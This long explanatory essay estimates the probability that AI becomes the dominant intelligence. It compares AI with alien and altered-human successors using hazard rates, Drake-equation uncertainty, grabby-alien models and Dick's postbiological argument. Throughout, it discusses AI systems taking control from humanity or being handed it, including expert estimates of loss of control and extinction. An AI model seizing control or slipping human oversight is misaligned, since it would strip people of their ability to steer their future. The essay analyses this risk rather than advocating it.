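# The Probability That AI Becomes the Dominant Form of Intelligence: Arguments and Evidence

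## What the question asks

The probability that artificial intelligence (AI) becomes the dominant form of intelligence is an estimate of how likely a civilisation is to lose control of its future to machines it built. Other possible outcomes are that intelligence from another world takes over, that the civilisation keeps control, or that it dies out without a successor. Nearly all the evidence concerns humans and their computers, because humanity is the only civilisation anyone has observed, but parts of the argument would apply to any species that learned to build thinking machines.

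People who give probabilities on this subject are often estimating different things. *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, a September 2026 CBS News report, includes two examples. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave more than a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, put the chance of losing control in the next few decades "way above 50%" if companies race without restraint to build superintelligent robots. (Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.) One person could hold both views because they concern different outcomes, periods and conditions. Deriving a probability of AI dominance from either estimate requires first defining "dominant".

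### Four meanings of "dominant"

In ordinary speech, a dominant species may be the most capable, the most numerous, the one that does most of the thinking, the one that controls the most resources, or the one whose decisions determine the future of the others. Other animals show that a species can rank high by one of these measures and low by another.

One way to compare species is by capability. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives humans about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain, against an estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees. Elephants have about 251 billion, but only 5.6 billion of those are in the cortex, the outer layer most closely tied to reasoning, so a bigger brain is not necessarily a cleverer one. Chimpanzees learn and use tools far beyond anything an ant manages, and their individual minds rank close behind those of humans. Yet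 this has brought them no power, and the survival of their forests depends on people.

Computers could come to perform most of the calculation on Earth while people went on choosing what to calculate. Ants may already do more of the world's thinking than people, if neurons are the measure, yet nobody would conclude that ants run the planet. *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) reports a survey that found about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every living human, although together they weigh only a fifth as much as humanity. *Arthropod spatial cognition* puts the average insect brain at roughly 100,000 to 1,000,000 cells. Together, these figures imply between 250 billion and 2.5 trillion ant brain cells per person, some three to thirty times the number in a human brain. This estimate is crude because it uses a range for insects in general,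 and people would have more brain cells in total than ants if the average ant had fewer than about 35,000.

Control of resources is closer to what people usually mean by dominance. Humans have altered 70% of the land surface that plants could occupy, according to *Circling the drain*, and by 2015 wild animals made up only 1% of the vertebrate biomass it counted, which excludes birds and amphibians. People and their vehicles also move more living mass than all land animals combined, according to *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*. Yet domesticated animals make up 76% of that vertebrate biomass, more than three times the human share, and eat much of what farms grow without controlling any of it. Even owners may have little control over what they own. An heir whose fortune is managed by a trustee decides little about its use, and people could likewise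 keep legal title to the world's property while AI systems chose how to use it.

The remaining meaning concerns decisions, and the estimate depends on it. A dominant intelligence is the kind of mind whose decisions do most to determine what happens to a civilisation and its resources. A successor is any intelligence that replaces the dominant one, whether people built it, evolution produced it or it came from elsewhere. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, with or without extinction.

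It is easy to slide from the claim that AI is more capable than humans to the claim that humans no longer control their future. *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026) makes the first claim in its title and the second in its subtitle, where humanity's destiny is "(mostly) out of our hands". Noah Smith, an economist and popular blogger, argues for this step by comparing humanity with Native Americans after Europeans landed, as the Chinese outlet Huxiu reports in *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026; roughly, "welcoming a future of deep disempowerment"). Native Americans' numbers collapsed, and although millions live in North America 500 years later, they lost collective control of their future. The comparison illustrates disempowerment without extinction well, but it is weaker evidence that the smartest party ends up in charge, because Smith attributes the Europeans' advantage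 to whole systems (writing, companies, shipbuilding, metallurgy, bureaucracy) rather than individual intellect. He also grants that humans currently own everything and AI owns nothing. He expects AI to be smart enough to change that, which is the point in dispute.

### Creation, copy or alien

A civilisation's own creation means a mind that the civilisation made. AI clearly qualifies, but humans with edited genes and human minds copied into computers are harder to classify.

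Edited humans who came to rule over everyone else would be a successor without being AI, since they would descend by birth from existing people. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, thought this category would not last long because engineers would move beyond biological materials. Protein survives only in a narrow band of temperature and pressure, and neurons switch less than a thousand times a second, while computer parts could already switch billions of times a second. A genetically engineered superhuman would then, he wrote, be "just a second-rate kind of robot".

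He preferred uploading, the transfer of a mind from brain to computer. In his account, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans the top few millimetres of the brain, and writes a program that behaves as that layer does. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the simulation and, if the simulation is accurate, notices no difference. The surgeon then makes the switch permanent, removes the dead layer and goes deeper, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a machine. Nobody can do anything like this to a human brain today.

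An uploaded mind would run on a machine but descend from a person. Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of Moravec's book for *The New Yorker*, doubted that this descent would count for much. He suggested that mortality shapes human life so thoroughly that "on the day when man makes himself immortal he makes himself extinct". Moravec's account somewhat supports this view, since the uploaded people in it speed themselves up, edit out boredom and merge their memories with other people's until identity loses its present meaning. A workable convention is to count uploads and edited humans as neither aliens nor AI. They are not aliens because they are a civilisation's own creations, and they are not AI because people inherited or copied their minds rather than designing or training them. The convention matters only if uploads or edited humans become dominant before AI does. For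 uploads, that looks unlikely in Moravec's account, where the surgeon who performs the procedure is already a robot with a full understanding of human neural architecture.

AI also differs from aliens in its origin rather than its strangeness. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in September 2026 of an "alien intellect exceeding our own". Pachocki (2026), *An Alien Mind*, describes AI as "grown more than designed", with engineers repeating a simple optimisation step on an enormous amount of computing power to produce a system that works in ways no one can fully describe. He infers that nobody can assume such a system adheres to human principles, or extends them to new situations as a person would. He adds that it could become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, without matching all of them.

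All of this describes what the mind is like. Its origin is not in doubt, since Pachocki's own colleagues trained it. Anthropic writes, in the document that sets out the character it wants for its AI model Claude, that Claude emerged mainly from "a vast wealth of human experience" and may be humanlike in many ways, but is neither a human nor a digital human. So an AI can be unlike people without being alien in the sense that matters here, which is about origin. A robot probe from another star would be both an AI and alien. Such machines may be common, since the historian of science Steven Dick has argued that most advanced civilisations may already be "postbiological", with machines for minds.

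### Butler, Good and Moravec

The idea that people might build their own replacements is older than the computer. In June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines". Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, wrote it under the name "Cellarius" and applied Darwin's theory to machines. He argued that machines had developed from the lever to the giant steamship *Great Eastern* far faster than any animal had evolved. In his view, human use did for machines what natural selection does for living things, and people kept adding the self-regulating power that would be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race". Butler concluded that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to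 people.

Butler expected the machines to be kind masters, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them breed. The machines would be dominant in the sense that they made the decisions, while people remained alive and even comfortable. His argument has a gap, because it is unclear which side is dominant as long as people control how machines reproduce. Butler answered only that more people every day were spending their lives tending machinery. He proposed, half in jest, destroying every machine at once.

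In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, expected that once machines began to think they would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage they would "take control", as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The British statistician I. J. Good (1962) proposed a mechanism in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He would start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then move up to that of a human baby and then of a baby Newton, educate the result, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design something better.

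A few years later, Good (1966) named the goal the "ultraintelligent machine". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Good defined it as a machine that would easily outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of mental work. He argued that it could design better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow (passages reproduced on organism.earth). It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He could thus imagine a machine that was by far the most capable mind on Earth but not the dominant one, because people still controlled it.

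Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) dropped the proviso and welcomed the result. He foresaw a "postbiological" world in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (quoted on organism.earth). He also estimated when computers would be powerful enough to match the brain. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each refreshed ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to compute each refresh. That makes a billion instructions a second for the retina, which he multiplied by 10,000 to get 10 trillion for the whole brain. Since the cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, he expected a supercomputer to match the brain in a little over two decades and a personal computer to match it in four. The calculation covers only capability, and Moravec assumed that control would follow.

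### Two questions in one

Butler, Good and Moravec all looked for humanity's successor among things that people make. Moravec wondered what would happen if an expanding machine civilisation met another one, and thought they might negotiate a merger, but he never considered that the others might reach Earth first. His question combines two others, whether any successor arrives at all and whether, if one does, it is AI.

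Someone can be nearly certain of "AI rather than aliens" and doubtful of "AI at all". A person who thinks that visitors from other stars are very unlikely in the next thousand years will say that any successor in that time would almost surely be made on Earth. That person can still believe that humans will stay in charge for good. "AI at all" is a much stronger claim, because it requires the succession to happen.

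An estimate of "AI at all" needs a time period, since "by 2100" and "ever" can have very different answers. It also needs several parts. The first is the chance that aliens arrive before humans build machines more capable than themselves. The second is the chance that civilisation lasts long enough, and keeps trying long enough, to build those machines. The third is the chance that the machines then gain control, either by taking it or through a handover, meaning a deliberate transfer of decision-making power. Some probability must also go to successors that humanity produces but that are not AI. Good allowed for these in 1962. If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, he put his hope in specially bred men and women, who might then find a way to raise it. The remaining probability covers futures with no successor, including those in which humanity keeps control and those in which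 it destroys itself.

### Probability for something that happens once

Probability here means how strongly a person with the available evidence ought to expect the event, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can't be measured as a frequency, as the chance of rolling a six can, because a civilisation cannot repeatedly lose its dominance to its own machines and there is no record of other civilisations to count. Treating probability as a degree of belief is called Bayesian, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, and Good worked in this tradition. When he wrote that it was "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling, he was stating his degree of belief, not an experimental result.

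A degree of belief is more than a mood because there is a rule for changing it:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

Suppose someone gives AI a 20% chance of becoming dominant, which is odds of 1 to 4. A finding that is three times as likely if AI becomes dominant as if it does not would raise the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. A finding that is equally likely either way would change nothing, however remarkable it is. Smith points to AI systems that earn gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but we would see such results whether AI goes on to take control or remains a tool that people control. They should change beliefs about AI's capability a good deal and beliefs about control much less.

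The rule also has no effect on anyone who starts at 0 or 1. According to Gizmodo, Good did not believe in God but kept a small positive probability for God's existence, because if he had been 100% certain, even God's appearance could not have changed his mind. Likewise, no evidence could change the mind of someone who is certain that machine succession is impossible or inevitable.

In 1962 Good guessed that the explosive stage would come in 1978, and a few years later he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one did, which is evidence against his timing and weaker evidence against such a machine ever arriving. Someone who thought in 1966 that the machine, if it ever came, had an even chance of coming by 2000 should have halved their odds of its ever coming once 2000 passed without it. Advances in AI since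 then raise those odds again.

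## How soon an alien intelligence could arrive

Aliens, a newly evolved species or genetically altered humans could each replace humanity before AI does. Statisticians compare rivals like these by giving each a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose red buses pass a stop at random, six an hour on average, and blue buses pass once an hour. The next bus is red with probability 6/7, because six buses in every seven are red. The same arithmetic applies to successors. If a is the rate for AI, b the rate for aliens and c the rate for all other successors together, then

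chance that AI comes first = a ÷ (a + b + c)

Because the events are independent, the probability that none has happened by time t is e^(−at) × e^(−bt) × e^(−ct), which equals e^(−(a+b+c)t). *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) combines two hazards in this way to find how likely a galaxy is to have escaped self-copying alien machines. At any moment before the first event, the chance that AI arrives in the next instant is proportional to a, and the chance that anything arrives is proportional to a + b + c. The ratio of these chances never changes, so the probability that AI arrives first is a/(a + b + c).

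With constant rates, one of the events is certain to happen eventually, so the formula doesn't show when. The chance that AI has come first by a date T is the same fraction multiplied by 1 − e^(−(a+b+c)T), the chance that any of the events has happened by then. This multiplier strongly affects the chance of getting AI at all by T, but not the odds of AI rather than aliens, which depend only on the fraction. Real rates also change (the rate for AI was close to zero in 1900), so the fraction must be worked out period by period. Human self-destruction would need its own rate in the sum.

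### Counting civilisations

The rate for aliens depends partly on how many there are. In 1950, when the press was full of flying saucers, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his lunch companions "where is everybody?", as *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) recounts. The fact that we see no sign of any other civilisation is now known as the Fermi observation. It looks puzzling to anyone who has worked through the Drake equation, a product of seven factors that estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy:

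N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets in each such system. Life starts on a fraction f_l of those planets, a fraction f_i of the planets with life produce intelligence, and a fraction f_c of intelligent species become detectable. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

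Astronomers know the first two factors in the Drake equation fairly well but have almost no evidence on some of the others. Their published values of N range from 0.0003 to 100 million. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that even this range is too narrow, because nearly everyone who uses the equation multiplies single estimates of each factor without accounting for their uncertainty.

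"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy model to show how single estimates can mislead. The model multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star, and each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Replacing each factor with its midpoint, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10^−44. But if a computer draws all nine factors at random from their ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many times, the galaxy is empty in 21.45% of cases.

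Both calculations give the same average, 100 civilisations per galaxy. In the random version, most of that average comes from a minority of draws with several high factors, and half of all draws give fewer than nine civilisations. With nine uncertain factors, draws often include a few small ones, which are enough to make the product very small.

Sandberg and colleagues then applied the idea to real estimates in two ways. They first repeatedly picked a value for each Drake factor at random from the published estimates and multiplied the values together. The median result was 100 civilisations in the galaxy, but 30% of the results fell below one, which they treat as humanity being alone in the galaxy. About 10% were so low that humanity would be alone in the observable universe. So a reader who trusts the experts collectively should put the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy at about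 30%, although most of the experts' own estimates imply a crowded galaxy.

For the other estimate they set the ranges themselves. The widest was for the origin of life, where the rate depends on unknown chemistry in an unknown volume of suitable material. Its standard deviation was 50 orders of magnitude, centred on a generous one origin of life per habitable planet. The median N fell to 0.32, and the chance of being alone rose to 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Uncertainty about the origin of life accounts for most of those chances, which were still 41% and 32% when every other factor was fixed at the most optimistic value in the literature.

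Those percentages leave out the Fermi observation. The paper includes it by using Bayes' rule to lower the weight of each possible N according to how badly it predicts an empty sky. How much the percentages change depends on which failure to detect other civilizations is used as evidence.

| Evidence used | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
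| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlement has ever reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Radio silence barely changes the estimate because astronomers have listened to so few stars, but the absence of settlers changes it a lot. Most estimates of the time needed to settle the whole galaxy are around ten million years, a small fraction of its age. The last row depends on the assumption that civilisations can and do travel between stars. If star travel is impossible, or if we would not recognise the settlers, the right answer lies somewhere between the top and bottom rows.

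Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, object that the calculation ignores the one civilisation we know about. Some of the sampled values of N are so small that a universe like ours would almost never produce a civilisation, yet it produced us. They compare this with a coin that has landed heads many times in a row, which is good evidence that the coin has two heads even though the run has already happened. They exclude every value that gives less than a 5% chance of at least one civilisation in the observable universe. In their rerun, the chance that we are alone falls from 48% to 32% for the galaxy and from 26% to 2.4% for the observable universe.

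The older view, which goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, is that our existence is not evidence about whether aliens exist, because nobody can observe a universe without observers. This disagreement matters a lot for whether aliens exist but very little for whether they will arrive. Baak and Snoek mostly rule out an otherwise empty universe, and the aliens this implies could be billions of light years away.

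### Civilisations that spread

The most developed model of when an alien civilisation could arrive comes from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). A civilisation is "grabby" in this model if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another such civilisation displaces it. The model's three parameters are how often grabby civilisations arise, how steeply their chance of arising grows with time, and how fast they expand. The Drake equation doesn't give an arrival time because it counts detectable civilisations, which need never leave home.

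The steepness comes from the idea of "hard steps". Suppose evolution must pass through n stages, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of having passed all of them by time T then grows as T to the power n. With the paper's middle estimate of n = 6, doubling the time available makes success 64 times as likely. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics, because a human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to turn cancerous. The estimate of n is based on Earth's timetable, mainly how soon life appeared and how long the planet will remain habitable for complex life.

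If the chance of advanced life appearing rises as a high power, n, of time, humanity looks oddly early. Many stars will outlast the Sun by hundreds of billions of years, and "If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" calculates that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today unless n is small and long-lived planets are mostly barren. Grabby civilisations would explain why we are early, because no newcomer can arise once they have filled space. Humanity's date is then a rough sample of the dates at which such civilisations begin, and can be used to estimate how often they arise.

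The estimate of how fast grabby civilisations expand is based on our not seeing any. Slow expanders would appear as patches far wider than the full Moon. Fast expanders arrive soon after their own light, so they have already taken over nearly every place from which they could be seen. Observers in places not yet taken over therefore tend to see nothing. In this model, grabby civilisations spread at more than half the speed of light and already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024), on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), describes the same possibility but notes that it fits poorly with the usual assumption in cosmology that our region is much like any other.

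Hanson and colleagues estimate that our descendants could meet a grabby civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years. In a scenario with n = 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of outcomes runs from 488 million to 2.2 billion years, and 1% of meetings happen within 19 million years. With n = 12 and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light, the middle half runs from 188 to 882 million years, and 1% of meetings happen within 6 million years. If that 1% is spread evenly over the years it covers, the chance of a meeting per century is about 5 in 100 million in the first scenario and 17 in 100 million in the second. These figures assume that our descendants set out to meet the aliens halfway. If humanity stayed at home, the wait would be at least twice as long.

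The hard steps are the most contested part, and Kipping says they have been forcefully challenged. His own model drops them and gives each galaxy a constant chance of launching self-spreading machines. At a tenth of the speed of light, such machines would have filled half the universe by now if even about one galaxy in a million had launched them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that expansion could be hard to see, in which case an empty sky is little evidence of how fast civilisations expand. That hardly affects the waiting time, because in the grabby model slower expansion goes with closer spacing between civilisations, and the two effects cancel.

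### What Earth's own record suggests

A cruder estimate uses Earth's history instead of a model of the universe. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, or 45 million centuries, and nothing from elsewhere has visibly taken it over. If takeovers happened on average once per 45 million centuries, a rate of roughly 2 in 100 million per century, the probability of none so far would be 37%. At three times that rate the probability would be 5%, so the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level is about 7 in 100 million per century.

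Selection effects weaken this figure. If aliens had taken over Earth a billion years ago, humans would not have evolved to calculate it. Observers will therefore find no takeover in their planet's past, whether takeovers are rare or common. On the strictest reading of this argument, the absence of past takeovers should not change anyone's estimate of how likely one is.

Still, luck could not plausibly account for Earth's survival at a high arrival rate. At 1% per century, a planet would stay free of aliens for 45 million centuries with a probability of e^(−450,000), and the observable universe has only about 2 × 10^22 stars. If each star had one planet, the rate would have to be below about 1 in a million per century, some fifty times the naive figure, for us to expect even one survivor. This bound is rough because it treats planets as independent, and it fails if the universe beyond our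 view is so large that some planet would survive even at a high rate. The rate may also have risen recently, as the hard-steps model implies. But the grabby model allows for both the selection effect and the rise, since it counts only civilisations that begin outside anyone else's territory, and its probability of an early arrival is within a factor of ten of the naive figure.

If the naive estimate is a thousand times too low, the alien rate is about 2 in 100,000 per century. Surveyed researchers expect human-level machines within decades, but someone very sceptical about AI might give it a 1% chance per century of becoming dominant. Even with these numbers, the formula gives a 99.8% chance that AI arrives first, provided one of the two arrives. The alien rate would have to be 450,000 times the naive estimate to match the sceptic's rate for AI.

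### Rivals from Earth

A new intelligent species would also take a long time to evolve. If the last stretch towards human intelligence was a hard step, the model used by Hanson and colleagues implies that it takes several hundred million years on average, and complex life on Earth has only about 1.1 billion years left. If it was easy for any lineage that already had large brains and hands, a better guide is the six or seven million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Even at that pace, the chance of a new intelligent species appearing would be under 2 in 100,000 per century. The species would also have to evolve while humans control which forests survive.

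Altered humans are a more serious rival to AI than aliens are, because they need no evolutionary time. Children born with edited genes would take about twenty years to grow up, so each round of improvement that depended on studying them as adults would take at least that long. A century allows four or five such rounds, while AI companies release stronger models several times a year. That favours AI, but by a far smaller margin than over aliens. If the sceptic who gives AI 1% per century gives altered humans 0.1%, AI comes first 91% of the time, and if both get 1%, it comes first half the time. There is no record from which to measure the rate for altered humans, so an estimate of "AI rather than any other successor" is much less secure than one of "AI rather than aliens".

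### Signals and sightings

If we detected aliens, they could still be thousands of years away from replacing us. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that another civilisation could detect humanity's ordinary radio leakage from about 59 light years away, and a deliberate beam such as the 1974 Arecibo message from as far as 4,800. A signal from 4,800 light years away would have been sent 4,800 years ago, and travellers who left at the same time at half the speed of light would need another 4,800 years to get here. The main exception would be a message that could cause harm before any travellers arrived, such as plans for a dangerous machine that people then built.

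A signal could even be mildly reassuring, because finding a neighbour would suggest that civilisations hardly ever expand. In the grabby model, each quiet civilisation has some chance of turning into an expanding, or "grabby", one. At the model's middle estimate, we should expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than ten thousand quiet civilisations for every grabby one. For one to be active now, the ratio must exceed ten million to one, assuming that each lasts a million years.

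Aliens who were already here would disrupt the calculation more. The "zoo hypothesis" holds that aliens know about Earth and leave it alone, which would explain the lack of recorded visits even if the arrival rate is not low. They might intervene when a species builds dangerous machines, in which case the hazards for AI and for aliens would not be independent. Critics cited by Kipping reply that the hypothesis requires every civilisation in the galaxy to follow the same policy for an immense time.

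As of late 2026, no official body has confirmed evidence of alien intelligence. In May, the United States began releasing its files on UFOs, officially called unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP). *Pentagon releases eighth batch of declassified UFO files* (Richardson, 2026) reported on 20 November that the latest batch includes a 1952 CIA study of hundreds of "flying saucer" reports. The Department of War's *Presidential Unsealing and Reporting System for UAP Encounters (PURSUE)* (2026) describes the cases in its archive as unresolved, meaning that the government cannot determine what the objects were, sometimes for lack of data. The department's previous review, published in 2024 when it was still the Department of Defense, covered nearly 80 years of reports and found "no verifiable evidence that any UAP sighting has represented extraterrestrial activity".

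*The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files* (Brown, 2026) reports that that position had not changed after five of this year's releases. The 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit, reported that the Pentagon's UFO office had traced hundreds of cases to balloons, birds, drones, satellites and aircraft, according to the office's head. He added that only a very small percentage of reports might be truly anomalous. Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, wants to stay "open-minded", David (2026) reported in October in *NASA chief Jared Isaacman wants to stay 'open-minded' about UFOs*. When pressed for his instinct, he suggested natural events or new military technology, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA Boss Jared Isaacman Says We Must 'Remain Open Minded'*. Some sightings would stay unexplained whether or not aliens visit, because cameras blur and witnesses misjudge distance, so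 unresolved cases should shift the odds only slightly.

### What the rates leave open

The claim that AI would come before aliens is therefore well supported. It holds even with a thousandfold error in the estimates, and two quite different methods give similar alien rates. But it would also hold if AI were almost certain never to take over. If the rate for AI were only 1 in 100,000 per century, AI would still come first 99.8% of the time against the naive alien rate, yet its chance of becoming dominant in the next thousand years would be 0.01%.

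## The argument that civilisations give way to their machines

One possible argument about the rate at which AI might take over concerns civilisations in general. If every technological species that survives long enough turns into machines or gives way to them, humanity probably will too. Steven Dick's claim that most advanced civilisations may already be postbiological rests on the fullest version of this argument. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, Dick (2003) asked what intelligence would look like after millions or billions of years of development.

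### Dick's three premises

The argument requires some civilisations to be very old, and Dick estimates their possible age from astronomy. He assumes that the universe is 13.7 billion years old and that the oldest Sun-like stars formed within about the first billion years. If intelligence on their planets took as long to evolve as it did on Earth, roughly five billion years, the first intelligent species would have appeared about 7.5 billion years ago. In our galaxy, the first would have appeared four to five billion years ago. Other astronomers he cites estimate ages between 1.7 and 8 billion years by different methods. All of these figures depend on Earth's pace being typical. If the hard steps in the grabby aliens model are real, few planets would have produced intelligence so early, and most civilisations would be much younger.

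The argument also requires civilisations to last. Humanity, the only known example, has had radio for about a century, so the evidence shows only that a technological civilisation can survive that long. Dick argues for a longer lifetime by considering the threats. Individual empires have fallen, but human civilisation has lasted five thousand years, and he thinks part of it would survive even a nuclear world war. An asteroid or comet big enough to destroy civilisation may hit every 300,000 years, and mass extinctions occur tens of millions of years apart. A species that had settled in space could survive these too, and might last billions of years. Dick concedes that none of this has "the certainty of rigorous deduction".

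The argument depends most on its remaining premise, that over thousands of years culture decides what a species becomes. Human brain capacity has not changed in 100,000 years, while culture can change completely within a few generations. Dick predicts the direction of cultural change with his Intelligence Principle, which holds that the main force driving culture is the effort to preserve, pass on and increase a society's knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He reasons that a society that turns down the chance to become more intelligent risks losing to one that takes it, as other human species lost to ours. He thinks genetic engineering offers only limited gains because it must work with the structure of the brain, and that the improvement will therefore eventually happen in machines.

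In Dick's timeline, a civilisation less than 100 years into its technological age is still biological. Between 100 and 1,000 years it may be a mixture of people, machines and engineered humans, and after 1,000 years it has almost certainly become a machine civilisation. If the biological phase lasts a thousand years and the machine phase a billion, only about one civilisation in a million is biological at any given time.

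Dick acknowledges that he has little basis for the Intelligence Principle. Social scientists have no accepted theory of how cultures evolve, and he says that even a good one would probably not predict our own future, let alone that of an alien civilisation. He therefore extrapolates from trends on Earth. He also assumes that machines can match human intelligence. Philosophers disputed this in 2003, but progress in AI since then has made it much easier to accept.

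Even if the principle is true, it doesn't show that machines would become dominant, because it concerns how much intelligence a society has and not who controls it. A society could follow the principle by building better and better machines and keeping them as servants. Dick himself describes such a case, from the physicist Frank Tipler, who imagined machines as intelligent as people copying themselves across the galaxy while a biological species stayed in control of them. Most of the minds in that galaxy would be artificial, but the biological species would still be dominant because it would decide what the machines did.

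Dick allows that moral objections could slow the change, and mentions the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's case for regulating biotechnology to protect human nature, but he expects such objections to lose their force over centuries. He also quotes a 1966 book by MacGowan and Ordway, who thought a society could avoid domination by its machines only by keeping them "distinctly subnormal" and by destroying them or wiping their memories at regular intervals. Few societies would keep that up for a thousand years. But the whole argument depends on MacGowan and Ordway's claim that a cleverer machine cannot be kept under control, which they assert without arguing for it.

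### The short window

Other writers have reached Dick's conclusion with a shorter argument. Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, says in *Looking for E.T.?* that a society able to contact other worlds is "at most only a few hundred years away" from turning to artificial intelligence. Humans built radios around 1900 and computers by 1945, he points out in *Electronic E.T.*, and experts already expect human-level machines. Because the machines would have no obvious limit on their lifespan, anyone who found an alien civilisation at a random point in its history would almost certainly find the machines.

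The philosopher Susan Schneider calls this the "short window observation", according to Gizmodo. In *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (Nautilus, 2015), Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, estimated that organic intelligence would remain dominant for one or two more centuries, followed by billions of years of machines. He thought astronomers would be very unlikely to catch aliens "in the brief sliver of time" before the change. Koberlein's *Alien Civilizations May Only Be Detectable For A Cosmic Blink* reports a 2025 paper by the astronomer Michael Garrett, who suggests that accelerating technology might leave a civilisation detectable to us for only a decade or two.

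The exact length hardly matters, since 200 years and 2,000 years are both tiny compared with a billion. The argument depends much more on whether the window closes with civilisations giving way to their machines, a condition its proponents tend to mention only in passing. Shostak (2017), in *Introduction*, draws his conclusions for the search for aliens after "assuming that something similar happens to other technological societies". In an interview in UConn Today's *Philosopher Ponders ‘Alien Minds’ for NASA* (2015), Schneider said that older civilisations might be vastly smarter than us "insofar as they survived their technological maturity". A year later, in an essay for Nautilus, she put the transition at perhaps a few hundred years, based on the human case, "the only example we have". Humanity has not made the transition, so that example is also a forecast.

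Schneider also prefers the word "postbiological" to "artificial", because a brain improved by purely biological means could become superintelligent without anyone calling it an AI. Some of the successors in her account are altered members of the original species, so an argument that postbiological minds are common supports a somewhat weaker conclusion about AI.

### What happens if few civilisations make the transition

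A small change to Dick's sum shows how much depends on that condition. Let s be the fraction of technological civilisations that end up with long-lived machine successors. Suppose that every civilisation has 1,000 biological years, and that the fraction s then has a billion years as machines. The biological share of all the years that civilisations exist is

biological share = 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + s × 1,000,000,000)

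| Fraction of civilisations that give way to machines (s) | Machine share of civilisation-years | Biological share |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Dick's figure of one in a million is in the top row, which assumes that every civilisation makes the transition. In the second row, only 1 civilisation in 100 ever has a machine successor, yet machines still account for 9,999 of every 10,000 civilisation-years. Similarly, few acorns grow into trees, but those that do live for centuries, so mature trees account for most of the years that oaks spend alive. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the machone share of civilisation-years about whether a particular civilisation will have a machine successor.

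Humanity is in the position of the acorn. If it is an ordinary civilisation, its chance of a machine successor is s, and the table shows that a person can believe s is 1% and still be almost certain that any detected alien would be a machine. Detecting a machine alien would therefore be weak evidence about s, because a detected alien is almost exactly as likely to be a machine if s is 1% as if s is 100%. It would show that the transition can happen, but not that it usually does. Detecting a biological alien would be stronger evidence, because a detected alien is about a hundred times as likely to be biological if s is 1% as if s is 100%.

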